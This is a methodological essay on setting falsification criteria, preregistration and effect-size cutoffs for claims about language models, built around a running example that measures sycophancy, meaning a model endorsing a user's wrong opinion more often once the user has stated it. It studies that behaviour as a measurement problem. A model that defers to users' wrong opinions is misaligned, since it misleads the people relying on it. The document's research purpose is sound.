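# Falsification Criteria and Graded Support for Claims about Language Models, and the Pitfalls of Preregistered Effect-Size Cutoffs

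## What it means to say in advance which result would refute a claim

A falsification criterion is a result, described before anyone has seen the data, that a researcher agrees to count as refuting a claim. Researchers could set such a criterion for many claims about language models, such as that a model answers less accurately in Swahili than in English, or that it tends to agree with whoever is asking. These claims describe tendencies, which no single answer can refute. A model that contradicts one user may still agree with most of the others. The researcher therefore has to say how strong the tendency must be for the claim to stand and how she will measure it. The tools for doing so come mainly from philosophy, psychology and medicine.

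In an invented example, a researcher claims that a model endorses a wrong opinion more often when the user has stated that opinion first. She writes 500 questions and asks the model each one twice, once with the user's wrong opinion in the prompt and once without it. The model endorses the wrong opinion on 150 questions in the first condition and 120 in the second. Many readers would conclude that the claim is correct, and some would conclude the same if the numbers were 125 and 120. To set a falsification criterion, the researcher states before running the test which pairs of numbers would make her give up the claim.

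### Popper's demand

The best-known statement of this demand comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture that became the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled working in Vienna in 1919 with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper described to him a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had also interpreted each of those earlier cases in light of the theory and then counted it as support. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory excluded. It could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, by saying that each needed to prove to himself that he dared to do it.

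He contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which physicists could use to calculate how far the sun should bend the light of stars that appear close to it. Astronomers photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and compared their positions with photographs taken at night. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper added in a footnote that about half of the shift also follows from older physics, if one assumes a ballistic theory of light. He offered this as a minor correction, but it affects the choice of a criterion, because finding some shift would not have favoured Einstein's theory over the older physics unless the shift was the right size.

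Popper stated the rule in another footnote, on the clinical observations of psychoanalysts. He wrote that real support comes only from observations made as tests, and that for this purpose "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". People must agree which observable situations would count against the theory. He asked what response from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself to an analyst's satisfaction, and whether analysts had ever discussed the matter. He also compared vague predictions to a soothsayer's trick, since they can hardly fail. The claim "The user's opinion influences the model" is vague in this way, because either a rise or a fall in agreement would fit it.

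### Size and uncertainty

An effect size is the magnitude of a difference or association. In the example, the model endorses the wrong opinion on 30% of questions when the prompt includes the user's opinion and on 24% when it doesn't, so the effect size is 6 percentage points.

A different set of 500 questions would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. When each question is asked both with and without the user's prompting, the standard error depends on how often the two answers differ. Suppose the model endorses the wrong opinion only with the prompting on 60 questions, and only without it on 30. The answers then differ on 90 questions, or 18%, and the model endorses the wrong opinion 6 percentage points more often with the prompting. The standard error is √((0.18 − 0.06²)/500), or about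 1.9 percentage points.

From this she can compute a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. The usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 2.3 to 9.7 points. Because the interval excludes zero, an ordinary significance test would reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is zero. Researchers commonly set this test to give a false alarm in 5% of studies where no difference exists.

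Studies also miss real effects. Power is the probability that a study produces a given result when the true effect has a specified size. If the user's opinion really raised endorsement by 5 points, a study of 500 such pairs would find a statistically significant difference from zero about 75% of the time. About a quarter of such studies would not, and a researcher who had agreed to treat that result as a refutation would wrongly reject the claim.

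### Why "not zero" is a low hurdle

Most published tests in psychology have checked only whether an effect differs from zero. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that this is a weak test and that it becomes weaker as research improves. So many influences act on any piece of human behaviour that two groups will almost never match exactly. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, Meehl and David Lykken found statistically significant associations in 91% of the pairs formed from 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Suppose a researcher uses a theory with no merit to predict only the direction of a difference. If some difference nearly always exists, the prediction will be right about half the time, and with a large enough sample the researcher will detect the difference and report a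 success.

Meehl observed that better measurement has the opposite effect in physics. Physicists usually derive a number from a theory, and a more precise instrument narrows the range of results that would agree with that number.

In the example, the observed difference must reach about 3.7 points with 500 questions before an ordinary test distinguishes it from zero. With 50,000 questions, which are easy to run on a model, the standard error shrinks to 0.19 points and a difference of 0.4 is enough. Almost any rewording of a prompt might produce a difference that large. Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for true experiments, where the researcher assigns the conditions, and he expected smaller departures from zero there. Prompt experiments are true experiments, so his 91% figure should not be applied to them. But his point about direction requires only that small effects be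 common.

In *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, Trott makes a similar complaint using an imaginary experiment in which someone drops anvils on some glass cups and feathers on others. The difference would be highly significant, but nobody would learn anything because nobody believed the null hypothesis. He adds that a researcher with enough freedom in designing a study can probably construct a situation where the prediction comes true. Researchers studying language models have this freedom too, since they can choose every word of the prompt.

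A prediction tests a theory harder when it leaves more ways to be wrong. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, illustrated this with an imagined theory of climate. No one would be impressed if the theory correctly predicted rain at some time next April. Correctly predicting rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days might be luck. Naming the seven days correctly would be harder to dismiss, and also predicting the inches of rain on each would suggest that the theory had considerable merit. Meehl preferred predictions of numerical values, even with rough tolerances, and recommended ranges or orderings where a theory could not supply them. "At least 5 percentage points" is a range, and it is a good deal riskier than "more than zero" because a true effect of 1 point falls short of it however many questions the researcher asks. It is still much less risky than the eclipse prediction,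 but few claims about language models come with a theory that would yield an exact figure.

Meehl also saw a difficulty in Popper's rule. A prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory, for instance that the measuring instrument works, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If endorsement does not rise in the example, the model may resist users' opinions, but it is also possible that the prompts stated the opinion too faintly or that the scoring program misread the answers. An investigator who counts a success in favor of the theory but blames the instrument for a failure is playing what Meehl called "heads I win, tails you lose". He admitted that much of science seems to proceed this way and that most people he had asked found it sensible.

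This difficulty is smaller for a narrow claim than for a broad theory. The researcher can list beforehand the signs that would make her discard the experiment instead of the claim, such as a scoring program that disagrees with human readers. She can then treat a result as refuting "the rate rises by at least 5 points on questions of this kind" and leave open whether models defer to people in general.

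### Two habits, and the practice that grew up against them

A criterion written in advance also guards against p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one succeeds and makes weak evidence look strong. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true; researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant.) In an example from Lakens's *Preregistration and Transparency*, a researcher obtains p = 0.08 with a test for a difference in either direction, then decides that a test in one direction was warranted and reports p = 0.04. Anyone who follows that policy doubles the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

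The other habit is HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) defined it as presenting a hypothesis suggested by one's results as if one had held it from the start. Suppose the researcher sorts her 500 questions into ten topics, finds a large rise among the medical ones, and writes an introduction explaining why medicine was the place to look. Even if the user's opinion had no effect on any topic, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one of ten independent topics reaching significance. Murphy and Aguinis (2019) cite surveys in which at least 30% of researchers admitted to HARKing. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) disputes the harms that critics attribute to it.

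Methodologists call an analysis confirmatory if the researcher fixed it before seeing the data, as she did with the single comparison across all 500 questions. They call the ten comparisons by topic exploratory because she chose them afterwards. The medical finding may well be true, but she needs new medical questions to test it because she noticed it in the results from the old ones.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot made this distinction in 1956. His article, translated as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (De Groot, 2014), allowed researchers to run statistical tests in exploratory work as long as they realised that such tests "do not have evidential impact". In 1969, in a passage that Lakens quotes, he advised researchers to work out the investigation on paper beforehand, including "a statement of the confirmation criteria", the choice of test and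 the significance level, with a brief reason for each choice. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, trace the idea to the philosopher C. S. Peirce (1839–1914), who wanted the hypothesis put as a question before the observations that would test it. Researchers still needed a way to prove when they had written their plans. In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan raised the possibility of a central registry, and passed on a colleague's suggestion that researchers post themselves a letter and keep the postmark.

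The registries come from medicine, where the United States Food and Drug Administration promoted them from 1997, at first to help patients find trials. The main committee of medical journal editors came to require that investigators register a trial by the time they enrol the first patient. Lakens reports that Kaplan and Irvin compared trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of 30 trials published before the registration requirement, 17 (57%) had statistically significant results, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published after 2000. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not be the whole cause. Researchers also don't always follow their written plans. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a comparison of trial protocols with the published articles in which 62% of trials had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome.

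Psychologists followed after 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine studies in a leading journal and claimed they showed that people can sense the future. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture, and did better than chance with erotic pictures (p = 0.013) but not with four other kinds. Lakens points out that running five tests requires a stricter threshold of 0.01, which the result misses, and asks whether readers should believe that Bem had predicted an effect for erotic pictures alone. The episode helped start the replication crisis, in which many established findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* proposed preregistration as a remedy: researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and only those analyses are called "confirmatory". Few psychologists had heard of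 preregistration in 2011, but by 2018, according to Wagenmakers and colleagues, 88 journals offered to judge studies on their plans, before any results existed.

### What a complete criterion fixes

In *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, the economists Kasy and Spiess (2022) write that an ideal pre-analysis plan specifies, for every possible set of data, which statistics the analyst will report. They note that a researcher working only for herself, with stable aims, would not need a plan. The need arises because the analyst may want a positive finding while the reader wants a valid test, and the reader cannot see the analyses the analyst left out.

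For a claim about a language model, the researcher must state in advance which verdict each possible result would lead to. To do this, she must specify what she will measure, the cutoff at which the verdict changes, and how she will treat uncertainty. In the example, she measures the difference in endorsement rates over 500 paired questions, in percentage points, and sets the cutoff at 5 points.

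It is easy to forget to specify how the rule treats uncertainty, but in the example the verdict depends on it. The estimate was 6 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 9.7. The result supports the claim if the rule requires only that the estimate exceed 5, but not if the whole interval must lie above 5. The result also doesn't refute the claim if refutation requires the whole interval to lie below 5. Under the two stricter rules together, any estimate between about 1.3 and 8.7 points would leave the question open, and the researcher can work that out before she tests the model.

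## Turning a claim about a model into one that a result could refute

The claim about wrong opinions began as the looser claim that "models are sycophantic", meaning that they flatter their users or defer to them. No result could refute it in that form. If one model contradicts its users, a defender can reply that other models agree with theirs. If a model sticks to the facts about history, the defender can reply that it may still praise bad poems. The researcher can rule out these replies by specifying, one at a time, the details that the claim leaves open.

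### Rewriting the claim

A researcher testing whether a model is sycophantic first chooses which behaviour to measure. People call a model sycophantic when it praises weak work, and also when it drops a correct answer because the user objected. A model could do one without the other, so she chooses a single behaviour, which is endorsing a wrong opinion more often when the user has stated it. This also specifies the direction of the effect, so a decrease in endorsement would count against her claim.

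A claim about "models" covers every language model, including ones that nobody has built. A researcher can narrow it by naming one model. The name needs a dated version because a company can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) names gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and records the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words.

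Next she describes the questions to which the claim applies. Her 500 questions represent a larger set, and if they were all about medicine, her result would apply only to medicine. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) came close to this mistake. It is a plan, not yet run on any model, for testing whether models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities alike, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the community they mention. In the first draft of 58 prompts, all three pairs meant to reveal unequal refusals had an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes, so any result from them would have applied only to that theme. The researcher settles on English general-knowledge questions with a documented answer and spreads them over many topics.

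"Endorses" needs a definition too. A model may repeat the user's opinion in order to reject it, and a program that searches replies for the opinion would count the repetition as agreement. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Answering in the User's Variety*, which studies whether chatbots answer people in their own variety of English, such as African American English or Singlish. They ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the user's request. The researcher can avoid the problem more easily by making the model finish by choosing from a list of answers and scoring only the choice. She must still decide how to score replies that choose nothing. If users' opinions make the model hedge more, leaving out the hedged replies would change the difference she measures, so she counts them as non-endorsements in both conditions.

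The remaining choice is the comparison, where a poor baseline can create an effect. Some Qistas questions describe two people, give too little information to say which of them did something, and offer "cannot be determined" as a third answer. Alseelawi and Aljumaily set aside the "cannot be determined" answers and compare how often the model names the person who fits the stereotype in the rest with one half. They do this because a baseline of one third, the rate expected from picking at random among all three answers, would mislead if a model never chose "cannot be determined" and guessed between the two people. That model would name the stereotyped person half the time, and its failure to abstain would be mistaken for prejudice. Excluding those answers shrinks the sample, however. If a model names someone on only 30 of the 60 questions, the test reaches 80% power only when the stereotyped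 share is 72% or more.

The researcher asks each question with and without the user's opinion and compares the answers. Adding the opinion also adds the wrong answer to the prompt, and the model might choose that answer more often no matter who mentioned it. A third condition that attributed the opinion to someone else would help separate the effect of the user holding the opinion from the effect of the answer appearing in the prompt. She does not include this condition and makes no claim about the cause.

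Her claim is now that, on English general-knowledge questions with a documented answer, this version of this model endorses a wrong opinion at least 5 percentage points more often when the user has stated it than when the prompt contains only the question. The 5-point cutoff needs its own justification. If refutation requires the whole 95% interval to lie below the cutoff, an observed rise of 1 point would refute the claim, because the interval would run from about −2.7 to 4.7 points. This claim is much less interesting than "models are sycophantic", and refuting it would not refute that broader claim.

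### Scope decides how tests combine

Suppose she had claimed instead that some model can be led to endorse wrong opinions in this way. One clear success would establish that claim, but no number of failures would refute it, because the next model or phrasing might succeed. To give the claim a falsification criterion, she has to limit it to a fixed list of cases, for instance by claiming that at least one of ten named models shows the effect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily make a similarly limited claim, that a model's refusals differ between groups on at least one social axis, such as region or gender.

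Failures on a closed list refute the claim only if the tests could have detected the effect. In a refusal test, a pair is informative only when the model answers one prompt and refuses the other. Qistas will have 50 pairs, and if 15 of them are informative, the test reaches 80% power only when the model refuses the same group in about 84% of those 15. The test would often miss a model that refused the same group in three quarters of the informative pairs, and detecting it reliably would take about 30 informative pairs. Qistas therefore plans to publish the smallest detectable effect beside every null result.

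A closed list also contains several tests, any of which can succeed by chance. If one success among ten independent tests is enough, the false-alarm rate rises to 40%, as it did with the ten topics (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Holm's procedure, which Qistas uses, brings this back to 5% or less. The researcher sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The stricter thresholds reduce power. At 0.005, her chance of detecting a true rise of 5 points drops from 75% to about 44%.

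Her actual claim concerns one model, and one test is enough for it. Qistas will instead run each model twice and count a hypothesis as supported for that model only if the corrected test succeeds in both runs. If it succeeds in only one, Qistas will report "not replicated". It makes no claim about models in general. Requiring two independent successes cuts a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but it also cuts 75% power to 56%. The two runs use the same prompts, though, so an unlucky choice of prompts would affect both. The second run mainly guards against randomness in the model's answers.

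A claim about models in general needs a sample of models, and asking one model 50,000 questions does not enlarge that sample. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example of a pattern that did not generalize. In its simulations, ten copies of a model talk to one another under rising social pressure, and an index measures how far their private reflections depart from their public behaviour. Earlier work with Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese had suggested three effects of ethical instructions on this index, for example that a short list of rules raises it. Fukui tested all three in four models and two languages. The full pattern appeared in only one of the eight combinations, Llama in Japanese, and not in Llama in English. That one success may not be independent evidence, because Fukui took the Llama runs from the earlier project.

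Related models can also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Kou and colleagues followed ten open models through training and found signs that a late stage, preference training, favours matching a user's British spelling over matching stigmatised dialects. In their preregistered analysis, the effect was in this direction for nine of the ten models, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only two. Six of the ten belong to the OLMo series and three to the Tülu series, and one OLMo model's preference data reuse the prompts from a smaller one's. If a feature these models share causes the effect, their agreement is weak evidence about models without that feature.

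The researcher would also have to say what "in general" means. A single clear exception refutes a claim about all models. Testing a claim about most models requires counting the models that fit it, and a claim about models on average can be true despite several exceptions. For one of their hypotheses, Kou and colleagues required the predicted pattern to appear in at least two of three fully open models.

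### When every criterion must pass

Researchers sometimes require a claim to pass many tests to guard against false alarms, but this makes even a true claim hard to support. If 27 independent tests each have 95% power, a true claim passes all of them only 25% of the time (0.95²⁷). To raise that to 95%, each test would need 99.8% power. Combined power is higher when the tests overlap, because a claim tends to pass or fail them together, but it can never exceed the power of the weakest test.

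Panossian used a rule with 27 criteria to test whether the layout of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. Panossian wrote five short accounts based on theories in psychology and neuroscience, such as how people trace a memory to its source. Each account appeared in two formats that used the same phrases. One used connected sentences of the form "With this held constant, if we change that, then this follows". The other put the phrases on separate lines labelled HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. Two GPT versions turned these texts into 320 small programs of 11 equations each. An ordinary program then changed the inputs and recorded how the outputs moved. If the labelled format leaves less room for interpretation, the two models' programs for the same account should respond more alike when they are built from that format.

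One stage of the experiment altered a single input at a time, and the other altered two together to see whether they interacted. In each stage, Panossian applied the 27 criteria to the raw responses and to a rank-based version of them, for a total of 108 evaluations. Support required passing all 108. An index measured how much closer the labelled format brought the two models' programs, on a scale from −2 to 2. It had to reach 0.15 with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Programs for the same account also had to be closer to each other than to programs for other accounts in at least 80% of comparisons, and every account had to show the effect in the same direction.

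The plan allowed three verdicts. A stage would be INVALID if it broke a rule about execution or data integrity, NOT_SUPPORTED if it ran properly but failed any criterion, and SUPPORTED if it passed them all. Panossian also fixed in advance the sentence that could appear in the paper under each verdict.

Both stages received a NOT_SUPPORTED verdict, with 19 of the 108 evaluations passing. Programs for the same account lay closer to each other in 47% to 52% of comparisons, which is about chance. In the two-input stage, one measure, the index, reached 0.52 on the raw responses (p = 0.001) but only 0.07 on the ranks (p = 0.03), below the required 0.15. Panossian noticed afterwards that ranking may compress the index and so make the same cutoff harder to reach, but left the verdict unchanged.

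If the claim were true and each criterion had 95% power, about five of the 108 evaluations would fail on average, but 89 did, so low combined power cannot explain this result. But nobody knows how much power each criterion had. The statistical tests treat the 320 programs as 16 independent blocks, and Panossian included no positive control (a planted effect that the method should detect). So the format may have no effect, or the method may have been too insensitive to find one.

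The verdict also concerns a very strong claim, that the labelled format helps for every account, on both scales, and with either one input or two. The same data give mixed evidence for the weaker claim that the format brings the two models somewhat closer on average. A long list of criteria suits a claim that implies every item on the list. The researcher's claim about wrong opinions implies only one thing, so it needs only one criterion.

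### Naming the refuting result

NOT_SUPPORTED is weaker than "refuted", and Panossian's plan had no verdict for refutation. Kou and colleagues registered five main hypotheses, each followed by "Falsified if" and the results that would refute it. This is closer to what Popper asked for, but the outcomes show that such conditions are hard to write.

Kou and colleagues predicted, for instance, that the gap between how closely models match prestigious and stigmatised forms of English would grow most during preference training. Any of three results would have falsified this: the previous training stage accounts for at least 80% of the final gap, the gap grows equally at every stage, or there is no gap. The gap instead shrank in all ten models. In one, it fell from 0.230 before either stage to 0.141 after the first and 0.087 after the second. None of the three conditions describes a shrinking gap,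 but Kou and colleagues still reported the prediction as unsupported and named the registered alternative that came closest.

Another prediction, about ability, was that when a user explicitly asks for a stigmatised dialect, models would produce at least 70% of its features at half or more of the rate found in authentic text. The prediction would be falsified if most features, in most varieties, fell below half the authentic rate. Three models reached that threshold on three, three and two of the five features counted for African American English. This result misses the prediction without meeting the criterion for falsification, and the outcome table lists it as partly borne out. A gap between support and refutation does no harm if the researcher has decided beforehand what to call a result that falls within it.

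A falsifier can also be too easy to avoid. Kou and colleagues retrained a small model with increasing numbers, or doses, of examples in which the preferred reply used the user's dialect. They predicted that the model would match the user's dialect more with each dose. They would count this as false if the rank correlation between dose and matching fell below 0.8, or if a separate score for following instructions dropped by more than 2 points. The preregistered plan had four doses, whose results can fall in 24 orders. Four of those give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more (the predicted order and the three that swap a single pair of neighbours). If the examples had no effect, the correlation would still reach 0.8 about one time in six. Matching barely changed at the planned doses, and they reported the prediction as unsupported there.

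The researcher can avoid the first two problems by defining refutation on the same scale as the claim. Any result whose whole interval is below 5 points then refutes the claim, including a result that shows a fall.

### What a tally of predictions can show

Authors who make many predictions often report how many came true. Fukui reports support for 8 of 12. Most of them were about how the four models would score on three keyword-based measures: how much a model deliberates, how consistently it applies its values, and how far it treats others as individuals.

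If each prediction had been an independent coin flip, eight or more of the twelve would have come true about 19% of the time. The real chances are hard to work out. At most 11 could come true, because one prediction was that Llama would score highest on consistency and another was that Qwen would. Fukui counts the Llama prediction as supported, but Llama led only in Japanese. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.398 and Llama 0.386. Other predictions use "low" or "high" without a cutoff. GPT-4o mini scored 54 on treating others as individuals. Fukui calls this moderate when describing the results but counts it as confirming a prediction of "low". If vague wording gave every prediction a 70% chance of success whatever the models did, the expected number of successes would be 8.4.

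The paper is also unclear about when Fukui recorded these predictions. One passage puts this before data collection, and another before the analysis of these particular measures. The timing matters because someone who has already read a model's transcripts can predict some of its scores.

A tally gives every prediction the same weight. One of Fukui's four failed predictions was that models which echo the wording of their ethical instructions also deliberate more, and it counts the same as the successful prediction about GPT-4o mini. A tally also counts overlapping criteria separately. Panossian's 19 passes do not make the theory 18% true, because some criteria test the size and the p-value of the same quantity, and the plan did not let a pass on one criterion offset a failure on another. Some predictions are neither hits nor misses. In Kou and colleagues' list of outcomes, one was untested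 and another only partly tested. A count is informative when the predictions are independent and each had a known chance of failing. Otherwise, readers do better to check the predictions that the main claim depends on.

### Blaming the prompt, the parser or the version

Meehl's complaint about investigators who blame the instrument only when a result goes against them concerns an older difficulty, known as the Duhem problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. In testing her claim, the researcher also assumes that the prompts convey the user's opinion, that the parser (the program that extracts the model's answer) works, and that the model stays the same throughout.

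These assumptions do fail. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily reviewed their first draft, they found that three prompts asked for the behavior being tested, with phrases such as "presenting both sides". A model that treats communities unequally might well have treated them equally on those prompts. The first reviewer found faults in 24 of the 25 groups of prompts before any model received them.

A faulty measure can also produce a result that supports a claim. Kou and colleagues first measured formality by counting parts of speech, and models appeared to answer dialect speakers more formally in 9 of 24 comparisons after the first training stage. But this measure had agreed with human judges on only 9 of 15 pairs of replies. The measure named in their protocol agreed with the judges on 12 of 15 pairs and found greater formality in 2 of the 24 comparisons. A researcher who checks a measure only after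 a disappointing result would have kept the first finding.

She can reduce her freedom to choose by fixing validity checks in advance, along with what happens if one fails. Qistas has such a check for its stereotype questions. Each ambiguous question has a twin that supplies the missing fact, and a model that answers fewer than 80% of the twins correctly gets the verdict "uninterpretable", whatever its other answers look like. In the running example the researcher might require these four things:

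- Two human readers agree with the parser on at least 95 of 100 sampled replies.
- The model can restate the user's opinion correctly in at least 95% of a sample of prompts.
- On 50 extra questions, an instruction to agree with the user raises endorsement by at least 30 points.
- The provider reports the same model version at the start and the end.

The third item is the positive control that Panossian's study lacked. If any of the four fails, she discards the run without drawing a conclusion in either direction.

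A rough calculation shows how much such checks can help. Suppose she initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and puts the chance of a fault that would hide any effect at 20%. Suppose also that a sound experiment misses a true effect 5% of the time and always comes out negative when the claim is false. The probability of a negative result if the claim is true is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24, so a negative result lowers the claim's probability to 0.24/1.24, about 19%. If the checks reduce the chance of a hidden fault to 2%, a negative result lowers it to about 6%.

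Validity checks set in advance can still leave room for argument. Panossian set 13 for each stage and gave them priority over the criteria for support, so that nobody could decide after seeing the numbers whether a problem "was fatal or cosmetic". The second stage failed a check that required every run to succeed at the first attempt, because three runs timed out while verifying stored files and Panossian repeated them. The software marked the stage INVALID. Panossian treats it as valid because the timeouts came before the program had read any of the data for those runs, and later checks found the data intact. This is reasonable, but the paper contradicts itself about whether the plan allowed it. One passage lists the failed check among the faults that invalidate a run, and another states that the stage met every condition on that list. The contradiction has little effect on the conclusion,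 since the stage failed most of its criteria for support anyway. If it had met them all, someone who already knew the results would have had to choose between SUPPORTED and INVALID.

Classifying a check as a support criterion or a validity check also changes what its failure means. Two of the 27 support criteria required the matches between programs to have enough structure to be meaningful, and neither was met in any analysis. These failures counted against the hypothesis, but they would have voided the study if Panossian had listed the two criteria as validity checks.

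No list of possible faults is complete. After a negative result, the researcher may notice that her prompts state opinions in stiff language that no real user would write, and she may be right that this weakened the effect. She can then write new prompts and criteria and test the model on new questions, but her first claim, about the prompts as she originally described them, stays refuted.

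## Choosing and justifying the effect-size cutoff

The claim about wrong opinions now includes a cutoff, and the verdict depends on it. If the whole 95% interval has to lie on one side of the cutoff, the example's interval of 2.3 to 9.7 points supports the claim with a cutoff of 2 and refutes it with a cutoff of 10. A critic who thinks the researcher picked 5 arbitrarily can dismiss any verdict the researcher reaches.

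Her cutoff should be the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would matter for her question. This is different from the effect she expects to find and from the smallest effect her study could distinguish from zero, which is about 3.7 points with 500 questions. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) advises researchers to consider all three, because a study can be informative about one and useless for another. If she planned for an expected rise of 15 points, about 55 questions would give her 80% power, but she would then miss a rise of 5 points about 86% of the time.

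### Whether every effect above zero matters

Some psychologists doubt that small effects should be called negligible. Funder and Ozer, and later Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, argued that effects that look small in a study can become important when they accumulate over time or reach many people. The argument seems to apply well to chatbots. If users stated a wrong opinion in a hundred million conversations, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in how often the chatbot agreed would add 100,000 endorsed errors.

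In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues agree that researchers should not dismiss an effect because it falls under an arbitrary label such as "small". But they object that people who defend small effects usually name one mechanism that would enlarge the effect outside the study and ignore those that would shrink it. Of 48 publications that cited Götz and colleagues, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered an argument against its importance.

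Both kinds of mechanism occur. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users in the United States, messages about voting changed the behaviour of recipients and their close friends. Marriage programmes in the United States are an example of the other kind. They were based on research with middle-class couples but served poorer ones, who did not always give the quality of their marriage the same priority. The programmes had positive effects at one site, no effects at six and negative effects at another. People can also get used to a stimulus, or resist it once they notice it. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant to state which mechanisms will operate and why, so that others can check the reasoning.

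In some cases any effect above zero matters. If a theory implies that a user's opinion has no influence, a reliable rise of 0.4 points refutes it. But a researcher who counts every rise as support for her claim makes that claim almost impossible to refute, because no finite number of questions can show that the rise is exactly zero. She needs a cutoff above zero and an argument that smaller rises don't matter.

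### Arguing from consequences

The most direct way to justify a cutoff is to consider what people would do differently if the effect were larger or smaller. *The importance of the smallest effect size of interest* applies this to alcohol and eyewitness memory and proposes a cutoff of one remembered detail, especially if the detail is incorrect. This would be much easier to defend in court than a cutoff in standard deviations, because a lawyer can imagine what one wrong detail would do to a witness's testimony.

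The researcher can justify her 5 points by comparing costs. Suppose an education company wants to put the model in a study app. Whenever a student states an opinion, the app could ask the model the same question again without the opinion and show that answer instead. The second request costs half a cent, so if half of the students' opinions are wrong, the company pays 1 cent per wrong opinion. Suppose also that a tutor, paid 40 cents a minute, needs half a minute to correct each error that the model has endorsed. Each endorsed error then costs 20 cents, and the second request pays for itself if it prevents at least one endorsed error for every 20 wrong opinions, which corresponds to a rise of 5 percentage points.

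The number of students does not appear in this calculation because the cost of the remedy and the cost of the errors both grow with it. The point about large populations therefore does not apply here, though it would if the remedy had a fixed price. If the company could retrain the model once for $48,000, and students were going to state 2.4 million wrong opinions, retraining would pay for itself at a rise of 10 points. With ten times as many students, it would pay for itself at a rise of 1 point.

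Her 5-point cutoff depends on the assumption that each endorsed error costs 20 cents. If a tutor needed only a quarter of a minute to correct an error, the cutoff would be 10 points, and if an endorsed error cost a dollar, it would be 1 point. The calculation leaves out the harm to students whose errors nobody corrects, and it ignores correct opinions, which may improve the model's answers. Each error would cost more if students carried it into later exercises, and less if they learned that the app agrees too readily and started checking its answers. She has no data on either, so she keeps 5 points and writes down her assumptions, which the company could later test against its own records. Someone deploying the same model to answer medical questions would need a lower cutoff.

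Engineers who compress a model to save money can argue in a similar way about how much accuracy the smaller version may lose.

### Asking the people affected, or asking experts

Medical researchers often base the cutoff on the smallest change that patients themselves report as an improvement or a decline. This ties the cutoff to something people experience, but it takes a lot of work and fails when people cannot perceive the effect. In *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest*, Riesthuis, Mangiulli and colleagues make this point about false memories, since people who have one may not know it. Similarly, users may not know that an opinion a model endorses is wrong. Even a user who knew which of her opinions were wrong would have to state 20 of them to see, on average, one extra endorsement from a 5-point rise in the endorsement rate.

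Because anchors would not work for false memories, Riesthuis and colleagues surveyed 41 memory researchers. One hypothetical experiment in the survey used lists of related words, such as piano, jazz and note. After seeing such a list, people often falsely remember a related word that was missing from it, such as music. Some participants received a therapy while recalling the words and others did not, and each could produce up to ten false memories. The surveyed researchers had to name the smallest difference between the groups that would matter in practice.

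Of the 34 who answered this question, 7 chose any difference with a p-value below 0.05, 6 chose a difference of one false memory, and 8 chose two or more. The other 13 gave different answers, including people who wanted a difference of only 0.01 false memories and one who wanted 6. When asked about theory instead of practice, 10 of 33 accepted any significant difference.

"Any significant difference" cannot serve as a cutoff, because the smallest difference that reaches significance shrinks as the sample grows. Riesthuis and colleagues accepted the disagreement among respondents, since a sensible cutoff depends on the context and purpose. They were more concerned that many respondents relied on convention or opinion alone, or gave no reason. They suggested procedures in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

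A later attempt went somewhat better. In the conference poster *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) studied what information researchers need and tried out a procedure for setting a cutoff with 57 memory researchers. Most could set one with the materials provided, and the poster proposes a consensus-based framework. But setting a cutoff is easier than agreeing on one, and the researchers in the earlier survey didn't agree.

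Experts may be more useful for estimating the quantities that inform a cutoff than for choosing the cutoff itself. A tutor knows how long it takes to correct a student who is sure of a wrong answer, but she probably has no considered view on whether 5 percentage points matter.

### Deriving the value from a theory

A sufficiently exact theory can supply the number. According to Lakens, a computational model that yields a specific value is a strong justification for the effect a researcher expects, but such models are rare. When one exists, the researcher tests whether the result falls close enough to the predicted value, so she also has to justify a tolerance.

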